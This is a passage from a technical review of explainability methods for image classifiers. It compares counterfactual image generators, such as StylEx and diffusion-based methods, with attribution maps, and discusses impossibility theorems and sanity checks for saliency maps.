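Their own method begins with a real photograph from the target class. It places a chain of codes between the original photograph and this example, and adjusts the codes in between so that neighbouring images differ as little as possible. A separate, adversarially robust network measures the differences, because its internal features match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. The method then lets the far end of the chain move, and repeatedly shortens the chain to the point closest to the original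 that the classifier still puts in the target class. Starting from a real example makes the search less likely to settle on an abnormal image near the original. However, the choice of edit also depends on this third network.

### StylEx: a generator trained alongside the classifier

A generator may also be unable to reproduce the features the classifier uses. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, encountered this problem with photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and subtle. Their method, StylEx, includes the classifier in the generator's training.

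StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, the generator learns by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Before it draws an image, StyleGAN2 converts the code into a long list of style coordinates, and many of these control one visible property each, such as the shape of the eyes. During training, an encoder turns each photograph into a code, the program attaches the classifier's output for that photograph, and the generator tries to rebuild the photograph from the two together. The training minimises

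$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}.$$

The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ rewards images that fool the discriminator, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the generator's behaviour smooth. $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between the rebuilt image and the photograph. The new term, $L_{\text{cls}}$, penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on those two images. If the generator smoothed away a small lesion, the classifier's output would change and this penalty would increase.

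After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that matter to the classifier:

1. It takes a set of images that the classifier does not put in the target class.
2. For each image, it shifts each style coordinate up and down in turn and records how much the target class's logit changes.
3. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. It sets aside the images on which that one change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

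StylEx can explain a classifier's decision about a single photograph by showing the coordinates that individually affect the decision most. It can also add changes one at a time, choosing the most effective each time, until the decision flips. In one example, a classifier had called a leaf sick. None of three changes had a large effect on its own, but together they made the classifier call the leaf healthy.

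Lang and colleagues tested the extra training by repeating the search with an ordinary StyleGAN2. They used 1,000 images for each classifier and allowed up to ten changes per image. On the retina classifier, the ordinary generator flipped no decisions because, trained without the classifier, it drew only healthy retinas. StylEx flipped every decision. On a classifier of sick and healthy leaves, the extra training raised the share of flipped decisions from 58.2% to 91.2%. On perceived age it made almost no difference (93.0% against 93.9%), probably because any good generator of faces can draw wrinkles and glasses. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes flipped only 25.0% of decisions, and flipping 94% took 40 changes.

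The method's main drawback is that every new classifier needs a new generator. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) says this requires too many resources to be practical for explaining several large models. It also notes that nobody had shown StylEx working on ImageNet, which has hundreds of very different classes.

### Diffusion models steered by the classifier

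Diffusion models made it possible to use one generator for many classifiers. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. For training, the program mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in proportions that depend on the step $t$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The network learns to predict the noise, which lets the program remove it in small steps.

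To edit a photograph, the program adds only part of the noise, to preserve the pose and layout, and then removes it. At each denoising step, it adjusts the image to raise the classifier's score for the target class. But an ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradients on them are unreliable.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, solved this with a method called DiME. At every step, DiME makes a copy of the noisy image, removes all the noise from the copy, and runs the classifier on the clean result. It then rescales the classifier's gradient from the clean copy and uses it to steer the noisy image. Other terms keep the result close to the original photograph. If no edit flips the decision, DiME increases the weight on the classifier and starts again, up to a total of three attempts. Making the clean copies is slow.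 With 60 steps of noise to remove, each attempt needs about 1,800 runs of the diffusion network.

Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, replaces the full denoising with a one-step estimate of the clean image, made by subtracting the noise that the network has already predicted in $x_t$. The method also rescales the gradients from the classifier and from the distance penalty to fixed lengths, so the same settings can work for different photographs and classifiers.

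These changes were not enough for ordinary classifiers. When Augustin and colleagues steered the process with a standard ImageNet network, the network's decision flipped even though the picture hardly changed. They therefore added an adversarially robust classifier, whose gradients are cleaner. DVCE follows the robust classifier's gradient, rotating it when necessary to keep it within a set angle of the gradient of the classifier under study. As long as that angle is below 90 degrees, a small step in the resulting direction still raises the score from the classifier under study.

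The edits became realistic. In one, a chimpanzee turns into an orangutan while the rest of the scene stays much the same. But many directions lie within the permitted angle, and the robust classifier determines which one is used. A feature in the final image may therefore be one that the robust classifier relies on more than the classifier under study does.

ACE (Jeanneret and colleagues, 2023) again searches over pixels freely, but uses the diffusion model as a filter. Before the image reaches the classifier, the program adds a little noise and lets the diffusion model remove it. On CelebA, this takes 5 of the model's 50 steps. The filter also removes the fine noise that an attack normally adds, so only changes that survive it can affect the classifier's decision. The search follows the gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps to the pixels.

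The filter can alter things it shouldn't, such as the hairstyle when the target is a smile. ACE therefore has a second stage that compares the edited image with the original, draws a mask around the regions that changed most, and restores the original pixels everywhere else. It draws the mask without using the classifier. An inpainting technique called RePaint then blends the two parts. Jeanneret and colleagues assume that the smaller changes are irrelevant, which is reasonable for a smile but less so for a faint change of tint across the whole picture.

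### Diffusion autoencoders: encode, shift, decode

All of these diffusion methods run a slow search for each photograph. If a generator has a well-organised latent space, a single calculation can replace the search.

Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, built such a generator by splitting the code in two. An encoder summarises the image in a semantic code of 512 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to generate the image with this code as a guide. Running the model's denoising steps backwards from the image gives the second code, a noise map as large as the image, which holds whatever the semantic code left out. Only small details such as strands of hair changed when they kept the semantic code and sampled new noise maps, whereas changing the semantic code produced a different person.

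The noise map allows the edited picture to still show the same person. On 30,000 photographs of faces, a standard StyleGAN2 with a code of 512 numbers rebuilt the images with a mean squared error of 0.016. The diffusion autoencoder's error was 0.007 from the semantic code alone and 0.00006 with the noise map. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, since its two codes together contain more numbers than the image has pixel values. But a faithful copy matters for explanation, because a viewer can't distinguish changes caused by rebuilding the photograph from the edit.

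Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, saw this happen with scans of broken vertebrae. StyleGAN2's copies looked similar overall but had mostly lost the cavity left by the fracture. They trained a diffusion autoencoder on unlabelled scans instead, and then fitted a linear classifier to the semantic codes. The boundary of a linear classifier is a flat surface, $n \cdot z + b = 0$, so its counterfactual is a reflection to the same distance on the other side:

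$$z' = z - 2\, \frac{n \cdot z + b}{\lVert n \rVert^2}\, n$$

In the two-number example, the reflection moves the code by $(-1.6, -0.8)$, twice the shortest move, and changes the score from 2 to −2. The program then decodes the new semantic code together with the original noise map. Atad and colleagues also use the distance from the boundary to grade severity. They can generate the same vertebra with a mild or a severe fracture by choosing the distance.

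This simplicity comes from explaining a classifier that takes the autoencoder's own code as input. A separate network that works on pixels has no flat boundary in the space of codes. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) therefore fit a linear approximation of the separate network, then cross the approximation's boundary along one chosen direction at a time. On simple synthetic images, their method made about 64 edits a second, while ACE made about one every 50 seconds. However, the quality of the edits is limited by how closely the approximation matches the network.

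### LeapFactual and flow matching

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, object to gradient search for two reasons. The gradients can shrink to nearly zero before the search reaches the target class, particularly when there are many classes. The search also stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, which can be too early. For example, a handwritten digit that the classifier labels a 6 may still lack the features of a real 6.

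LeapFactual uses flow matching, which trains a network to carry points from one distribution to another. The program draws a random noise vector $z_0$ and the code $z_1$ of a training image, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to output the velocity $z_1 - z_0$ at that point. The network also receives the class that the classifier assigns to the training image. Following the learned velocities forwards turns noise into a code typical of that class, and following them backwards turns a code into noise.

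To edit an image, the program first turns it into noise by running the flow backwards with the current label, a step Cao and colleagues call lifting. The network already has the label, so the noise only has to retain what the label leaves out, such as the writing style of a digit. The program then runs the flow forwards with the target label, a step they call landing, which adds the features of the new class.

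Suppose, as a simplification, that each face's code is a single number. Blond faces centre on 3 and other faces on −3, and one woman's code is 3.5. Lifting removes the 3 and leaves her individual 0.5. Landing then adds −3, which gives −2.5. The result is a typical dark-haired face, but the change is larger than necessary. LeapFactual therefore makes many small leaps, lifting and landing only a fraction of the way each time, and checks the classifier's output after each one. When the class part of her code is 40% old class and 60% new, her code is $1.2 - 1.8 + 0.5 = -0.1$. If the classifier's boundary is at 0, the leaps can stop there.

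An optional last stage continues past the decision boundary by making each landing slightly larger than the lifting before it. The resulting image looks more like a real member of the target class, so it can make a better training example. But it is a weaker explanation, because the classifier had already changed its decision before this stage began.

LeapFactual uses only the classifier's decisions and needs no gradients, so in principle it could explain the judgements of a human annotator. To test this, Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, in place of a person sorting faces into smiling and not smiling. After 5 leaps, 70.6% of 1,024 edited faces had reached the intended class, and after 20 leaps, 99.3% had. The drawback is that the flow learns everything that tends to accompany a decision, including features the classifier ignores.

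### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Bender and colleagues' 2025 method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, combines a diffusion model with three other mechanisms. They derived these mechanisms from requirements Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explanations of expert systems. An explanation should describe the system truthfully, be understandable to people, and contain enough information to act on.

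The first mechanism is a smoothed copy of the classifier. Bender and colleagues argue that a classifier's score has many small dips and bumps, even among realistic images. A search for the nearest image that changes the classifier's decision may end in one of these dips, and the result would explain little about how the classifier behaves in general. They therefore train a second network, built from smooth functions, to imitate the classifier on blended and deliberately perturbed images. The search follows the gradient of this copy, passed through the diffusion model. The original classifier's output still determines when the search stops, so every successful edit is valid for that classifier.

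The method also keeps each edit sparse, changing only a few things, because a viewer can take in one clear change more easily than a faint mixture. Like ACE, it penalises the $\ell_1$ distance and uses RePaint to restore regions that changed little. ACE restores them only once, at the end, when putting back the original pixels may undo the flip or otherwise damage the edit. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer restores them after every step, so its search only considers sparse edits.

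Finally, a lock makes the second edit differ from the first. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first edit removes the bow tie, the lock stops the next search from changing it again, so the search has to change the hat or the background. The preference for sparse edits leads it to the hat. In the two-number example, the first edit would lower $z_1$ by 1. With $z_1$ locked, the second would have to lower $z_2$ by 2, and the viewer would find out about the makeup. Someone trying to repair a classifier needs both edits, because fixing one shortcut may leave another in place. Most photographs yield only one or two distinct edits.

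Bender and colleagues removed each mechanism in turn on synthetic images of a small square against a plain background. They had trained the classifier to judge the background's brightness instead of the square's.

| Version | Decisions flipped | Flips that also fooled a fresh imitation | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Without the diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 88.8 | 74.8 |
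| Without the smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| Without sparse edits | 100% | 93.6% | 61.7 | 6.5 |
| Without the lock | 98.0% | 89.0% | 94.0 | 7.4 |

Sparsity has a maximum of 100. Diversity compares two edits of the same image. A score of 0 means that they change the same features in the same proportions, and 100 means that the changes are unrelated. Opposite changes would score above 100. The smoothed copy matters most here, because without it the search got stuck almost every time. The other figures in that row are therefore based on very few images. The lock works as intended, since diversity falls sharply without it.

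The column on fresh imitations, Bender and colleagues' measure of fidelity, is harder to interpret. The method searches using one imitation and the test uses another, so the test would not detect an error that both imitations make. The images are also far simpler than photographs.

### What advocates claim

Advocates first argue that a counterfactual image shows what would have to change as well as where. Lang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes lions from cheetahs partly by the size of their eyes. A heatmap could highlight the eyes but not show that their size mattered. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) makes the same point about chest X-rays, where a heatmap that highlights an organ doesn't show whether the organ's density or its shape influenced the classifier.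 Jeanneret and colleagues imagine a person who wants to know what to do differently after a photo booth rejects their passport picture.

Advocates also argue that an edit can show properties that have no particular location, such as colour, texture or image quality. The argument is strong when the generator can draw the property and the method doesn't suppress it. ACE and the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer use masks that favour small areas to keep edits readable, which makes it harder to show some of the properties that matter most to advocates.

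Their third argument is that an edited image is an intervention on the input, and anyone can check its effect by running the classifier on it. Augustin and colleagues value this for debugging, because it gives a developer a concrete image that the classifier labels differently. An attribution map can't be tested as directly, because the result of removing the highlighted pixels may depend on what replaces them.

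Running the classifier on an edited image tests the edit as a whole. If the woman's hair gets darker and her lipstick disappears, one run shows that the two changes together flip the decision. Finding out whether the lipstick mattered takes two more images, with one change each. StylEx comes close to providing these, because it shifts one style coordinate at a time and reports the effect of each. Lang and colleagues also note that an edit can change the classifier's output without changing the true label, because the classifier may be biased. Exposing such a bias is one purpose of the method.

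Producing several edits of each photograph answers part of the objection that a single counterfactual leaves things out. But in their survey *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) note that few image methods try to produce several, and that too many alternatives can overwhelm people or suggest contradictory accounts of the same decision. They also ask whether the edits are stable. With tabular data, slight changes to the input can produce a drastically different counterfactual, and they leave open whether generators make this better or worse. Even for an unchanged photograph, DiME can return a different edit on every run, because it draws new random noise each time.

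## The case for using both

Two similar classes can produce nearly the same attribution map. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat photograph whose maps for "Egyptian cat" and "Persian cat" both highlight the face. Their counterfactual image shows that the classifier distinguishes the two classes by longer, fluffier fur.

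Edited images have the opposite weakness. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier called it a bulbul. The edit changed the bird's head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes, or several together, could have changed the classifier's decision, and a viewer is likely to pick the explanation that fits what they already believed.

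An attribution map can narrow down where to look, and a counterfactual edit can then show what matters there. If a generator may change only the jay's head and the classifier's decision still flips, then a change to the head caused the flip. Pathologists can likewise choose the tiles that contribute most to a slide's score and then edit them.

### Editing only where the map points

Sobieski and colleagues impose the restriction with a mask $R$, which is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. The edited image $\tilde{x}$ must satisfy two conditions:

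$$\arg\max_k f_k(\tilde{x}) = y', \qquad (1 - R) \odot \tilde{x} = (1 - R) \odot x$$

Here $f_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, $y'$ is the desired class, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first condition requires the decision to change, and the second requires every pixel outside the region to keep its original value.

The region comes from Integrated Gradients. The pixels with the highest attributions are usually scattered, so the program divides the image into small squares and adds up the absolute attributions in each. It keeps the highest-scoring squares, up to a set share of the image, such as 10%. Because it uses absolute values, the region can include pixels that counted against the original class.

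An inpainter then fills the region. Most diffusion methods add noise to the whole photograph, but this inpainter was trained on pairs of masked and complete images, so it needs noise only inside the mask. The classifier therefore receives the real surroundings at every step. Like DVCE, the method steers each step with the classifier's gradient on an estimate of the finished picture, but it doesn't need an adversarially robust classifier to clean up that gradient. It can also start from a partly noised copy of the original content, which preserves more of the object's shape.

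Sobieski and colleagues tested the method on a standard ImageNet classifier, using about 2,000 photographs for each of three pairs of similar classes. The table compares their best settings, which let the generator edit 10% of each image, with two earlier methods.

| Classes | Method | Decisions flipped | FID (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | ACE | 81.0% | 67.7 | −0.25 |
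| | DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | −0.21 |
| | Region-constrained | 94.7% | 8.0 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah and cougar | ACE | 95.0% | 74.1 | 0.12 |
| | DVCE | 99.0% | 46.9 | 0.49 |
| | Region-constrained | 100% | 17.2 | 0.92 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | ACE | 97.0% | 107.3 | 0.34 |
| | DVCE | 98.5% | 46.6 | 0.60 |
| | Region-constrained | 100% | 23.0 | 0.92 |

FID measures how far the edited images, as a group, differ from real ones. The comparison favours the new method because 90% of each edited image is the original photograph, which Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge may skew the score. COUT, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how quickly the classifier switches class as the edit is copied into the original photograph a few pixels at a time, starting with those that changed most. The high values mean that a small part of each edit produces most of its effect on the classifier.

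### Softer restrictions

An earlier combination used the map as a penalty instead of a fixed boundary. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, worked with driving scenes, where an existing method asked the user which kind of object to edit, such as the traffic lights. They objected that the smallest change that flips the decision might involve some other object. Their method gives a GAN both the photograph and a Grad-CAM map $s$, with values from 0 to 1, and adds this term to the generator's training objective:

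$$\lVert (x - \tilde{x}) \odot (1 - s) \rVert_1$$

Changing a pixel by 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.05 where the map's value is 0.9, and 0.45 where it is 0.1. The generator can still edit areas that the map marks as unimportant, but the higher penalty discourages this.

Luu and colleagues use Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the network's internal grids by their measured effect on the score instead of by gradients. They keep the region where the map exceeds 0.5 and edit it with Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator that works in a latent space. At each step, the program computes the gradient $u$ that moves the code towards the target class and sets it to zero outside the mask $m$. The shortened gradient still points in a useful direction, because

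$$u \cdot (m \odot u) = \sum_i m_i u_i^2 \geq 0.$$

As long as some of the gradient survives inside the mask, a small enough step still moves the classifier's output towards the target class.

On the same three pairs of classes, this method flipped 98.5% to 100% of a standard classifier's decisions. Raising the map's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 shrinks the region. In a test on 100 images, the higher threshold made the edits sparser (COUT rose from 0.79 to 0.84) but cut the share of flipped decisions from 100% to 95%.

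Luu and colleagues' restriction is less strict than Sobieski and colleagues' because the generator has to decode the whole image, including the background. They adjust the decoder for each photograph to reproduce the background closely, and the remaining error is too small to see. But classifiers can respond to changes that people can't see, so this method doesn't completely rule out the background as a cause of the change in predicted class.

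### What a flip inside the region proves

When a strict mask confines the edit to one region, a flip in the classifier's decision proves that changing the region was enough to change the decision, but not that the classifier had relied on that region for its original decision. Sobieski and colleagues' own experiments show how different these claims are.

In one experiment, they discarded the pixels with the highest attributions and chose the region to edit from the rest. Even when they used only the 40% of pixels with the lowest attributions, editing a tenth of the image flipped 77.7% of decisions for zebras and sorrels and about 93% for each of the other pairs. In another experiment, they assigned irregular masks to photographs at random. Masks covering 10% to 20% of the image flipped between 87.6% and 96.9% of decisions.

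A likely reason is that a map for "zebra" marks the evidence for "zebra", whereas an edit can succeed by adding evidence for "sorrel" wherever there is room. Flipping the decision is therefore a weak test of the map. On the zebra and sorrel photographs, editing the 20% of the image chosen by Integrated Gradients flipped 97.4% of decisions. Editing the 20% chosen by Grad-CAM flipped 87.1%, no better than editing the random masks, which were the same size or smaller.

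The unchanged part of the image may also matter. Sobieski and colleagues describe an edit that adds a red eye to the bird's head. The red eye might count towards "bulbul" only in combination with another feature already in the photograph, in which case the same edit would have no effect on a photograph without that feature. They warn that a convincing edit of one region can make people overconfident, and that the classifier may also rely on shortcuts that the edit didn't touch.

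The region can also be chosen without a map. Sobieski and colleagues used a segmentation program to select the lemons in a photograph of mixed fruit, and making them more orange changed the classifier's prediction from "lemon" to "orange". They also selected regions by hand, and found that giving a cat a tiger's colouring on either its paws or its snout was enough for the classifier to classify it as a tiger. Choosing the region directly is a better way to test an existing hypothesis, while a map is more useful when nobody knows where to look.

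### Turning an edit into a map

The generator can also come first. It edits the image, and a program then subtracts one version from the other to produce a difference map.

The latent-shift method from *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* is a simple example. It computes the classifier's gradient with respect to the image's code once, then moves the code different distances along the gradient's direction. It decodes each shifted code into an image and records the largest change at each pixel in a map. It measures these changes against the decoder's copy of the original image, so copying errors don't appear in the map.

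In *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions*, Fontanella, Li and colleagues (2024) applied latent shift to a classifier of brain CT scans. Their labels recorded whether each scan showed a stroke lesion, but they had no outlines of the lesions. They changed each scan's code until the probability of a lesion fell below 0.01, subtracted the resulting image from the original scan, and displayed the 1% of points that had changed most. The map usually highlighted the lesion when it was clear, but the highlighted points were more scattered when it was faint.

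Fontanella and colleagues reason that the points most affected by changing the class are the ones relevant to detecting a lesion, but how much a pixel changes also depends on the generator. Suppose a single code number $z$ sets the lightness of the hair, $h = z$, and the redness of the lips, $r = 2z$, and that the classifier's logit for "blond" is $3h - 1$. Moving $z$ from 1 to 0 lowers the logit from 2 to −1 and flips the decision. The hair changes by 1 and the lips by 2, so the difference map is brightest on the lips, which the classifier ignores.

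Changes of shape cause another mismatch. If an edit shrinks an enlarged heart on an X-ray, the pixels in the middle hardly change, because they still show heart. The difference map is brightest around the edge, even if the classifier responds to the size of the whole organ. A radiologist reading such a map has to know that a bright rim can mean the heart is too large.

Difference maps are not clearly better at finding lesions, either. In *ACAT*, Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) replaced latent shift's single straight line with 20 small gradient steps and a penalty for moving far from the original code. They checked whether the brightest pixel of each map fell in the correct one of six brain regions. The pixel was in the correct region for 65.1% of scans with their method, 61.3% with an ordinary gradient map, 58.4% with latent shift and 11.7% with Grad-CAM. The first three figures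 each have a standard error of about two percentage points, so their method's lead over the gradient map could be due to chance. The test also compares each map with the lesion's location, but the classifier may not have used the lesion.

Bender and colleagues suggest using counterfactuals as reference images for attribution, which could fix the problem in the lips example. If Integrated Gradients takes the edited image as its baseline, the hair gets $1 \times 3 = 3$ (its change times its gradient) and the lips get $2 \times 0 = 0$. This removes changes that the classifier ignores from the explanation, but it can't add features that the generator left unchanged, for the same reason that a black baseline gives black pixels no credit.

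### When the map is wrong

If the map misses the important region, a generator restricted to the map's region can't correct the mistake. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Generation and Anomaly Detection in Brain Images* (Fontanella, Mair and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such mistakes with a method that uses both combinations in sequence. The method starts with an ACAT difference map and keeps the brightest 10% of pixels as a mask. A diffusion model trained only on healthy scans then redraws the masked area, while a second, deterministic way of running the same model restores everything outside it. The method blends the two parts at every step to avoid a visible seam, then subtracts the result from the original scan to make a new map.

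The maps were compared with outlines of brain tumours using the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match.

| Source of the mask | Dice score of the final map |
|---|---|
| ACAT difference map | 0.699 |
| Gradient map | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.539 |
| No mask | 0.616 |

The ACAT map scored 0.591 by itself, so redrawing the area improved the score considerably. Redrawing can help because the diffusion model can leave healthy tissue inside the mask almost unchanged, which removes that tissue from the new map. But with masks from the two weaker maps, the method did worse than with no mask. A different way of running the diffusion model without a mask reached 0.677, so even with the best map, the method scored only slightly higher than the strongest alternative.

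These scores measure how well the method finds tumours. The classifier influences the result only through the first map, because the diffusion model redraws the scan without using the classifier. The final map may therefore outline a tumour more accurately but represent the classifier less faithfully.

A region constraint also excludes image-wide features such as a colour cast or overall brightness, because a generator that may edit only a tenth of the picture can't change the lighting everywhere. The region can be enlarged, but only so far. Sobieski and colleagues' inpainter was trained on masks covering 20% to 30% of the image, and its results deteriorate once the region exceeds about 45%. Difference maps allow image-wide edits but don't show them clearly. If darkening the whole photograph flips the decision, the map is an almost uniform grey, and the viewer learns more by comparing the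 two photographs.

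## Whether an attribution map predicts how the classifier responds to change

People usually read an attribution map as showing cause and effect. If the map for "blond" is bright on the hair and faint on the lips, they expect darker hair to lower the score and lipstick to leave it unchanged. Both expectations can be wrong, even when the map comes from Integrated Gradients and divides the score exactly among the pixels.

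### A feature with no credit that still matters

Suppose a classifier for brown hair takes a single number $x$, the lightness of the hair, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its score is $f(x) = x(1 - x)$, which peaks at 0.25 for a middling shade and is 0 at both ends. For a person with white hair and the usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives

$$(1 - 0) \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha) \, d\alpha = 0.$$

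The map gives the hair an attribution of zero, although the hair is the classifier's only input. Darkening the hair slightly, to $x = 0.9$, raises the score to 0.09, and darkening it to $x = 0.5$ raises the score to 0.25. The photograph and the baseline both score 0, so the zero attribution is correct as a description of the difference between them but wrong as a prediction of what happens when the hair changes.

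A second classifier always outputs 0, and a third outputs $-x(1 - x)$. Both score 0 on white hair and give the hair an attribution of 0. Darkening the hair doesn't change the second classifier's score, but it lowers the third's. Someone who has only the prediction and the map can't tell the three classifiers apart.

A large attribution also doesn't show whether the score will rise or fall when the pixels change. If $x$ is the brightness of the hair, the function $5x$ gives the hair an attribution of 5, and so does a function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 6 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls to 5 at $x = 1$. Darkening the hair from 1 to 0.9 lowers the first score from 5 to 4.5 but raises the second from 5 to 6.

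### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that this problem is general. They treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the classifier $f$ behaves near an image $x$, such as whether darkening the hair would raise the score. Let $F_1$ be the set of classifiers for which the answer is yes and $F_0$ the set for which it is no. The user sees only the map $\Phi(f, x)$ and answers yes with some probability $h$ that depends on it. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity is the chance of correctly answering no, each in the worst case:

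$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f, x)), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big(1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\big)$$

Someone who ignores the map and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two numbers sum to 1. The theorem is that, for the methods it covers, no way of reading the map does better:

$$\text{Sens} + \text{Spec} \leq 1.$$

It covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, the axiom about weighted sums of networks. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both do.

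The theorem also assumes that the set of possible classifiers is moderately rich. Roughly, it must be possible to change a classifier's behaviour away from the image without changing it near the image. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Classifiers that add up a separate effect for each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, show why the result holds. Integrated Gradients gives feature $j$ an attribution of exactly $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. This formula doesn't include the slope of $g_j$ near the photograph, so one can choose any slope there and still give the attribution any value by adjusting $g_j$ near the baseline.

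The theorem applies to practical questions such as those about recourse and shortcuts. In recourse, a person wants to know which change would turn an unwanted decision into a better one. In the search for shortcuts, a developer wants to know whether the output depends on a feature such as a hospital tag. A correctly computed attribution map can be useless for either purpose.

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures here, so the theorem proves only that some classifiers have misleading maps, and a network trained on photographs may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested Integrated Gradients and SHAP on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and there too the methods often did little better than guessing.

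Some researchers have responded by changing the methods. *VARSHAP* (2025) attributes the problem to SHAP's dependence on how the model behaves far from the input, and proposes a more local measure based on variance. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that give up either condition, but this alone doesn't make their maps good predictors of how the classifier responds to change.

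*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about strongly correlated features, such as blond hair and makeup in CelebA. One classifier may rely more on the first feature and an equally accurate one more on the second, so no single ranking of the features can be true of all such classifiers. This is a problem for general claims about which features matter, but a map can still describe one particular classifier correctly.

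### How far the gradient can be trusted

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient remains informative about very small changes. In the brown-hair example, the gradient at $x = 1$ is −1, which correctly predicts that darkening the hair slightly will raise the score.

The difficulty is knowing how small a change has to be. At $x = 0.6$ the score is 0.24 and the gradient is −0.2, which again suggests darkening the hair. Going down to 0.5 does raise the score to 0.25, but going down to 0.3 lowers it to 0.21. If the gradient has size $g$ and can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a step of length $s$ in the favourable direction raises the output by at least

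$$g s - \tfrac{1}{2} \beta s^2,$$

which is positive for any step shorter than $2g / \beta$. Here $\beta$ is 2, so the prediction is safe for steps shorter than 0.2. If $\beta$ were 200, it would be safe only below 0.002. The gradient map doesn't include $\beta$, and for a deep network the user rarely knows it.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) turned this into a general theory. The theory starts with all the functions that the user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. An explanation rules out some of these functions, and it counts as informative if those that remain can produce fewer patterns of output on a random sample of other inputs than the full set could.

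By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the function could be any differentiable function. Given any finite sample, one can reshape the function very close to the original input to produce the required gradient, without changing its value at any sampled point. The gradient becomes informative if we know limits on how steep the function is and how fast its gradient changes. SHAP is similarly uninformative if the function could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree's depth is limited. Collecting finitely many more explanations doesn't help.

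Anyone who prefers counterfactual images because of the impossibility theorem faces an equally serious version of the same objection. An edited input with a different label shows the label only at that point, and the classifier may behave differently right beside it. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest one is informative, because every closer input must share the original's label. But practical searches don't guarantee finding the nearest one.

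Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data, and their test is whether an explanation rules anything out with certainty. A trained image classifier is not an arbitrary function, and an explanation that fails this test may still make some behaviours more likely than others. They accept that such explanations are useful for debugging and exploration, but for high-stakes uses they recommend adding information about the function's complexity or stability. They also note that adversarially robust classifiers, whose outputs change more smoothly, often have gradients that people can interpret.

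### Maps of networks with random weights

A weaker requirement is that a map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They used an ImageNet classifier and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

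Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no training data.

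A person could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of layers were randomised. But the attributions had changed sign almost at random, so their ranking stopped correlating with the original as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird remains visible because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's outline still appears.

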